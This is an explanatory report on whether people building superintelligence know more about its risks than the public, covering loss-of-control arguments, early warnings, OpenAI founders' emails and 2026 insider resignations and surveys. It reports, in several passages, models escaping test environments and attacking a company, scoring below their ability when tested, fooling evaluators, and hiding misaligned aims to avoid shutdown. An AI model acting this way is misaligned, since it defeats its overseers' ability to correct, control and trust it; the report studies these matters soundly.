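# Whether the people developing superintelligence know more than the public about its risks, and secrecy in AI research

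## What could AI developers know that the public does not?

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field, does not exist yet. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build it, and some of their own researchers say publicly that it could kill everyone. These companies do much of their work in private. They see their models (the trained programs at the core of AI systems) before customers do, run tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and see firsthand whether their research is speeding up or stalling. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party to a decision has relevant information that the others lack. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a significant asymmetry can develop when an industry does its own internal research on the effects of its technology.

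The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that new firms can join this group at any time. A company may also build a frontier model for its own research and never offer it to anyone else.

### Why anyone expects danger

The main worry is loss of control, an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, raised versions of this worry decades ago. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, lists three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they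 had the opportunity to do so.

The tendency could come from misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better on some measure, but the measure captures only part of what they want. Even with a good measure, the model can learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This hardly matters in a game, but people who argue that AI is dangerous apply the same reasoning to a system much cleverer than its overseers. If such a system had a slightly wrong aim, being corrected or shut down would interfere with that aim, and hiding the mismatch would be a good way to avoid both.

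Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control, but their evidence stops before December 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that by September 2026, models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

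The experts disagree mainly about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. A company that has already built its next model can learn about the first two before the public does, at least for that model. It has much less of an advantage in predicting what its rivals and governments will do.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A person inside an AI company might know any of several things the public does not: arguments about the risks, their own private estimate of how likely disaster is, what they have seen models do, or how fast the work is moving. Establishing each of these requires different evidence.

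People can reason about AI's risks without inside access. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, but no better at being correct. Anyone can read that result and infer that a more capable system might fool its testers. To show that insiders are ahead in such reasoning, someone would have to produce a memo or an email containing an important argument that was published much later or has still not been published.

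Staff at AI companies may give colleagues different estimates of the risk than they give the public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said openly that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10 percent. An anonymous survey or a leaked conversation could show that others there have higher or lower estimates. That would reveal hidden opinions, but it would be evidence of hidden knowledge only if estimates also changed when people gained access to inside information. The evidence for this is thin and mixed. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the safety group Redwood Research, Buck reports that some company employees moderately changed their views on misalignment after learning how their employers train models and handle the problems that come up. Other researchers at these companies told Buck that the proprietary material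 had not changed their views much.

Developers may also have observations that the public lacks, including the behaviour of unreleased models, the results of internal tests, and accidents. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, is a fairly clear example. By Buck's account, it existed under the name Q* from at least November 2023, and OpenAI released it in September 2024. For those ten months, some staff knew of a jump in ability that outsiders could only guess at from rumours. One could settle most claims of this sort by using dated logs and test reports to compare the day the company saw something with the first day an outsider could have seen it.

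A company could release every model promptly and still be the only one that knows how quickly the next is coming. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Training had begun on August 28, so the public learned of it eleven days later, and only because the company chose to disclose it. Good evidence that insiders know much more than the public about the pace of progress would be an internal measurement, such as how much AI speeds up the company's own researchers, that differs from the best estimate anyone could make with public models.

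### Knowing, believing and not knowing

Insiders often make several of these claims together, and listeners tend to trust all of them as much as the best-supported one. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a long public warning about the race to superintelligence. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that some of what Coxon says is true and some is speculative, and that Coxon is qualified to speak about only part of it. About three years at the two companies qualify Coxon to describe what people there are thinking, which is the part Marcus liked, but not to forecast that humans might be extinct in five years.

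The same sorting applies to a thread that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in response to Coxon. Marks wrote that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. Somebody observed this, and records can confirm it. Marks also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. That can be an accurate report of their beliefs even if the beliefs are wrong. Finally, Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. This describes the state of the science, and if Marks is right, no company is hiding a solution.

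Bengio and colleagues build this last distinction into their account of why AI is hard to govern, treating information asymmetries separately from gaps in scientific understanding. On the side of asymmetry, these are the things that developers know and often do not disclose:

- what data they used to train a model, and how they acquired and processed it
- which safety problems arose during development
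- how the model performed on internal evaluations
- how they develop their models and assess the risks
- what their internal systems can do, where these are more capable than anything the public can use

Training data bears directly on safety. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, and an auditor who cannot see the data will struggle to judge whether a company has filtered it well. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their data secret, such as intellectual property and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot simply build their own copy of a leading model to study, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

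The gaps in the science are at least as serious. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. They often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, and they cannot offer the quantified assurances that older safety-critical industries must give. Test results can also be misleading, so a company may hold secret results that are reassuring but wrong. In one study, models that researchers tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and in experiments some have scored below their real ability.

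Insiders have themselves been surprised by developments in AI. Buck writes that ChatGPT's reception in 2022 seems to have astonished even the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most staff at American AI companies seem to have expected. Insiders also don't know everything that is known within the industry, because companies keep secrets from each other and restrict access to projects internally. Still, Buck thinks that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from that of a well-connected outside researcher to that of the chief executive.

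Whether developers already know about a given danger matters for policy. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter sceptical of talk about superintelligence, discuss the writer Derek Thompson's argument that AI justifies extraordinary government action partly because even developers don't know some of its risks. If Thompson is right about those risks, forcing companies to open their files would not uncover them, because somebody would first have to do the research.

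A company can also publish a claim but withhold the evidence for it. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. Without these, nobody outside Google could check whether the agents had written the system themselves or copied existing code, which is easy to find online for a toy operating system.

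### Three answers

People who argue over what the companies know tend to give one of three answers. The answers conflict less than they appear to, because each focuses on a different kind of knowledge.

Many current and former employees of AI companies say the companies have private evidence that the public needs to judge the danger. In June 2024, thirteen of them, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies possess "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the size of various risks. The companies, they wrote, have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) called the companies'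 internal and often private development of AI a serious threat to society. Joe Benton, a former manager at Anthropic, wrote after leaving its safety team that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing" (quoted in *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Benton added that the public could also be unaware of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing rate.

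A weakness of this answer is that the people who give it have often offered few specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the 2024 letter, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Confidentiality agreements may have kept the signatories from saying more, as the letter suggests, or they may have had little more to say. Their silence is consistent with both explanations, so the letter is good evidence that employees thought they had important information but weak evidence of what it was.

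Others hold that the important arguments are already public and that most people have ignored them. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued in September 2026 that the threat is real and that humanity must heed the warning signs at once, a complaint more about inattention than secrecy. Nolan notes that the concerns are not new, citing a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to extinction or something similarly severe. Buck has tried to estimate how little the secrets add. Buck's median guess is that joining a frontier company would be as useful for making AI go well as owning a crystal ball that shows everything a researcher would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The company staff Buck asked gave a similar median. On this view, most of what anyone knows about misalignment does not depend on the details of how a particular company trains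 its models.

That figure is an informal guess, and it applies to a researcher who hears the industry's gossip and talks to company staff all the time. The gap must be wider for an ordinary voter or legislator. Buck also expects the gap to grow if one company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, since a company with a secure lead would feel less pressure to release its models. AI would then also advance much further in two and a half months than it does now.

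The remaining answer is that insiders are about as uncertain as everyone else and may exaggerate the risks. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, for example, wondered in a September 2026 post whether things were moving too fast and wrote "I'm honestly not sure" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories of rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress investors, and considers the companies' damage to the environment a greater threat. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed.

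Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when the September warnings appeared, so it is reasonable to suspect a financial motive. That suspicion fits executives better than Coxon, who quit and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. But the signatories of the 2024 letter thought that financial incentives push AI companies to avoid effective oversight, and a company with that aim would do better to play down the danger.

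## Were the dangers discussed in private before they were debated in public?

Archivists and lawyers have made public many papers on the dangers of superintelligence, some more than seventy years old. In nearly every case, the argument was already in print or on the radio when people were making it privately, though often where few people would find it.

### From the radio to the best-seller list

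Turing's 1951 warning about thinking machines was public. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk he gave in Manchester, predicted that such machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, catalogues it as a lecture to the '51 Society, which sounds like a university club but was a BBC radio programme in which a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. Anyone with a radio could have heard the prediction eight years before it appeared in print, when Turing's mother included the text in a biography in 1959.

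Turing also raised the subject in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. If a machine could think, Turing said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing compared the prospect to pigs or rats superseding humanity, except that "this new danger is much closer", and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on Turing's attitude to such fears, treats the passage as a joke about people who were afraid of machines. Turing did put the prospect among the irrational reasons for disliking the idea of thinking machines, but also called it "certainly something which can give us anxiety", so a listener could reasonably have taken the passage as a joke or as a serious concern.

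Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960, he argued in the journal *Science* that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. Scientists were therefore arguing in public about what is now called misalignment before most people had seen a computer.

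In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and set off an intelligence explosion. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The essay appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a specialist series bought almost entirely by university libraries. Good later became more pessimistic, but this change of mind stayed private for years. The 1965 essay opens with the idea that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In an unpublished autobiographical note of 1998, Good suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". James Barrat quoted the note in a 2013 book.

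At a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His symposium paper soon spread online, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a version the same year.

Much of the discussion then moved to internet mailing lists. Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote to the Extropians list, a forum for people with high hopes for technology. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and the following year started SL4, a list for people who already took such ideas seriously. These were small groups with their own jargon, but anyone could join, and SL4 had a public archive. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put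 its main arguments online and did not make its research private by default until 2018.

SL4's members did have one well-known secret, the text chats from an experiment Yudkowsky ran in 2002. He played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade a volunteer to let it out. Two volunteers gave in, and Yudkowsky has never released the conversations. The results were public, though, and people outside the mailing list have cited the experiment as a reason to doubt that humans could contain a clever machine.

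Some private conversations also left public records. In 2011, the charity evaluator GiveWell held talks with people from the institute and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, directs readers to notes of those talks.

Shane Legg was perhaps the clearest early example of an insider speaking openly. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In June 2011, three years before Google bought the company, Legg answered a blogger's questions on LessWrong, a public forum that Yudkowsky had started. Legg gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, and ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, Legg guessed that the chance within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5 percent,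 maybe 50, and said that nobody had a good estimate.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to bookshops in 2014. It became a best-seller despite being a dense book by an academic philosopher, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The field was still tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

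### Behind closed doors in Puerto Rico

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico. The organisers invited no journalists and asked participants not to share one another's remarks without permission. Musk, Bostrom, Legg and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, all attended.

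An open letter followed within days, and thousands of people eventually signed it. In mild language, the signatories asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial while avoiding its pitfalls. Only an attached paper on research priorities raised the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. The letter did not mention that some signatories thought AI might end humanity, but this was easy to learn elsewhere. Musk had told an audience at MIT the previous October that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and soon after the conference he gave the institute $10 million for research on such risks.

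The participants apparently agreed on a public text that was weaker than what several of them believed. This is common with joint letters, because the wording has to be acceptable to the least worried person the organisers want to sign. The letter is therefore a poor guide to what the participants privately thought, but it is hardly a cover-up.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made a much better test possible. Musk had founded the company in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its purpose as a nonprofit. OpenAI released some of the founders' emails to defend itself, and court filings contained more. A forum user gathered both sets in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The Verge catalogued further messages, released as trial exhibits, in *All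 the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

The founders had also been writing and speaking in public throughout. At the end of February 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, on why people should fear superhuman AI. The post recommends Bostrom's book and makes the same basic argument, that an AI would not have to be evil to wipe people out, since most goals could make use of resources that humans need.

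In the first week of March, Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked the US and all other governments to regulate the technology. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they worked. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work only on computers cut off from networks and let third parties review parts of the code. Altman doubted that such safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, and cited the AI-in-a-box experiments. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts. VentureBeat covered the post the same day, and Dataconomy followed that week with *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

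The table shows the founders' private messages alongside their public statements at the time. The founders often wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

| Subject | Private messages, from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and The Verge | Public statements |
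|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Musk, November 2015: AI is "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat". Brockman, January 2018: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." | Altman, February 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*: "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Whether anyone can stop AI | Altman, May 2015: "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first | Altman, March 2015: regulation should slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys |
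| Concentrated power | Brockman and Sutskever, September 2017: Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" | OpenAI's charter, April 2018: a promise to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" |
| How soon | Sutskever, July 2017: a chance of AGI from an overnight experiment in as little as four years, given the right algorithm | Altman, March 2015: "probably still decades away". Sutskever, in a talk in November 2018: near-term AGI is a serious possibility |
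| Dangerous releases | Altman, October 2015: a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous | OpenAI's launch announcement, December 2015: no mention of such a board |

The founders held nothing back from the public about the risk of extinction. If anything, Altman spoke about it earlier and more bluntly in public than in private. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) notes that he told a conference audience in June 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, but Altman also suggested that the US government spend $100 billion on AI safety research.

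The founders also took arguments from the public internet. In January 2016 Hassabis warned Musk by email that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly was "actually very dangerous". Hassabis linked to a blog post for the reasons, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which compares the plan to sending every household instructions for a nuclear weapon that explodes if its builder gets anything wrong. He added that there were "other important considerations" but did not spell them out. This is the closest thing in the released messages to a hint that someone had an unpublished argument about the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. His reply is about secrecy as a policy and relies on the blog post's reasoning.

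### What they kept to themselves

The private messages differ most from the public record when the founders discuss particular people. Musk and Altman spoke publicly of spreading AI widely, but in February 2016 Musk wrote privately that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They raised the same concern about Musk, writing that he had said any control would be temporary but had shown during the talks that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

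A few months later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, texted that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that this was possible. These messages are good evidence of how little the people building AI trusted one another, but they contain rumour and suspicion, mostly from competitors, and are a poor guide to what Hassabis intended. Someone who read OpenAI's charter in April 2018 would have found a sound principle about concentrated power, but could not have known that seven months earlier two of the company's founders had accused a third of seeking that power. For a voter or a regulator deciding whether these companies could govern themselves, that accusation was probably the most useful information in the correspondence.

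Expectations about timing also stayed private for between ten and sixteen months. In a July 2017 memo, Sutskever argued that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four or five years, and that the world was "not prepared" for the results. In April 2018, Zilis told Musk that rapid progress by OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota was making people inside the company worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. OpenAI published a related analysis that May, showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year. Sutskever gave a public talk on near-term AGI in November.

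The private forecasts were not very good, though. Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020 only the chatbots were close. The same memo included a promise to completely solve adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI system) by the end of the following month, but nobody did. In January 2018, Brockman believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. An outsider who read these emails would have gained useful knowledge of what OpenAI's leaders expected, but also several false beliefs about the future.

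Plans and motives were also discussed in private. Altman's first recorded pitch for what became OpenAI, in May 2015, was a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would develop the technology before Google did. His blog posts from three months earlier, which called for regulation, contain no hint that he might start a laboratory. In June, Altman told Musk that a planned public letter on regulation should wait until the lab was under way. He proposed releasing it then with a message saying, in effect, that starting the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Because Altman had already proposed such constraints publicly, delaying the letter hid little about the danger, but the message would have misled readers about where the ideas came from.

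In private notes from September 2017, which Fortune (2026) quoted, Brockman also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That month, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions and was why they had not pushed harder on who would control AGI.

This large archive is incomplete. The two sides in a lawsuit chose much of what became public, and some passages are still redacted. The founders also saved some sensitive matters for conversation. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he "would prefer not to put" details of fundraising and hardware in email, and Musk and Zilis agreed to continue their exchange about Hassabis by phone. Someone could have made a secret argument about extinction only aloud, but that would be odd, because they wrote freely about dictatorship, money and their distrust of each other, all of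 which were more embarrassing.

### How the trial ended

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026) and traced OpenAI's origin to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for siding with humans. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep such matters out. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her telling lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks.

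The trial therefore added more about power than about danger. Its exhibits showed that Hassabis wrote the 2016 warning, from which an earlier release had blacked out his name, and revealed the proposed Safety Board and the texts about slowing him down. Altman testified that the founders had asked what would happen to control of the company if Musk died. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quotes Musk's answer as Altman remembered it, "maybe I should pass it to my children". Brockman testified that he feared Musk would hit him during a confrontation over absolute control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that an OpenAI employee said Musk had responded to a challenge over AI safety with the word "jackass". This testimony concerns events years earlier,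 and much of it came from Musk's opponents in the case, so it deserves less weight than the emails the founders wrote at the time.

No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders meant what they wrote about benefiting humanity. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

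### Silent or ignored?

One could read this history to mean that a small circle understood the danger first and did not tell the public. A few hundred people on mailing lists were discussing the end of humanity in detail when almost no one else had heard of the idea. Several of them, or people they influenced, later founded or funded the leading AI companies. When those people met in Puerto Rico, they shut out the press, and the letter they signed afterwards left out the worst possibility.

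The alternative is that the circle published nearly everything and few people believed it. There is good evidence of disbelief. In 2016, a *New York Times* researcher asked Musk's office to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical". In July 2017, the month of Sutskever's memo, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and no law followed. Musk also testified that he had tried to warn President Obama when AI "was not good enough to seem scary smart", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

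That remark helps explain the disbelief. In 2015 the most impressive AI systems could caption photographs and play old video games. Altman called the technology a mortal threat but guessed that it was decades away, and a sensible reader could accept both claims and still worry about something else first. The founders also did not always try hard to persuade people. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent.

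For the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, the second reading is much closer to the truth. No known private document from an AI developer gives an important reason to expect extinction that was not already public. The first reading is more accurate on narrower matters, such as how soon the founders expected AGI and whom they feared might control it, because they knew things about their own beliefs and conduct that outsiders could not have learned from published work.

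### May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had used an AI system that seemed clever. Some looked for what its makers had said before. In April 2023, a forum user reposted Sam Altman's essays under the title *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* and was surprised that so few people seemed to have read them.

Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs and did not correct the misreading. Gary Marcus, an AI critic who was also testifying, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman spoke of "significant harm to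 the world" but did not mention extinction. The line had been online for eight years, but nobody at the hearing discussed what it meant.

Within a week Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published an essay on governing superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within ten years, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* found Altman's position consistent with the 2015 posts but questioned whether a few months of progress justified such a change in the public conversation.

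On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Legg and Sutskever signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement gave no argument, evidence or probability, and the idea was decades old. But the heads of three leading AI companies had now signed a warning that explicitly named extinction. It was too short to be mistaken for a warning about jobs, and newspapers around the world reported it the same day.

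## Do people who build AI rate the danger higher than the public does?

People in the industry expect much more capable AI, much sooner, than the public does. It is far less clear that they rate the danger higher, because more than a quarter of American voters tell pollsters that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. The extinction statement of May 2023 contained no probabilities, but by the autumn of 2026 some of the people who build AI were giving them in public, and pollsters had repeatedly asked Americans about the risk of extinction.

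### A resignation and a reply

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

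Most of Coxon's warning was about the future. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners. He reported one observation from his own work, that models detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, which researchers had already described in print.

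Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

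Hubinger's admission about the plan is the strongest evidence in this exchange, because he runs the relevant research and should know whether Anthropic has a plan. His job helps him much less in estimating the chance of extinction.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Coxon and Hubinger had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of several AI companies published on July 28, 2026. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The named signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

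The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They reason that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

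The statement does not mention extinction. The blogger thezvi, who reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the omission was sensible because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. The signers' views varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while OpenAI's Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Nate Soares thought the wording did not go far enough and complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking into other companies or future AI replacing humanity.

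The list therefore shows that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but not how many of them expect a disaster. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, so employees who signed it weren't opposing management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Who expects more from AI?

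The best comparison of company staff with the public is about AI's future capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public.

The item was the hardest of eight tasks, which began with writing everyday emails. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether anyone would actually use AI for it. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the survey, Park (2026) notes that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve.

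The two groups differed even more about their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5 percent of US workers. Sacher and colleagues also put people's answers into an economic model, which projected that the US economy would grow by 17.1 percent in 2030 based on the typical employee's answers and 5.4 percent based on the typical adult's. Even the public's figure is about twice the country's usual growth rate.

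Experience is one likely reason for the gap. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. Employees who have seen this happen may reasonably expect further speedups. But software research may be unusually easy to speed up, in which case they would be wrong to generalise from their own work to everyone else's.

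The two samples differed somewhat. Morning Consult, a polling company, recruited the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff, and roughly a quarter of them responded. The adults could also answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12 to 21 percent who did so on each question. These differences could not plausibly explain the gap of 52 percentage points. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 percent.

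AI researchers in general have given later dates. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. Outperforming people at everything is much harder than making one great discovery, so the date doesn't contradict the staff's answers. The forecast is also old, and may well have moved again since.

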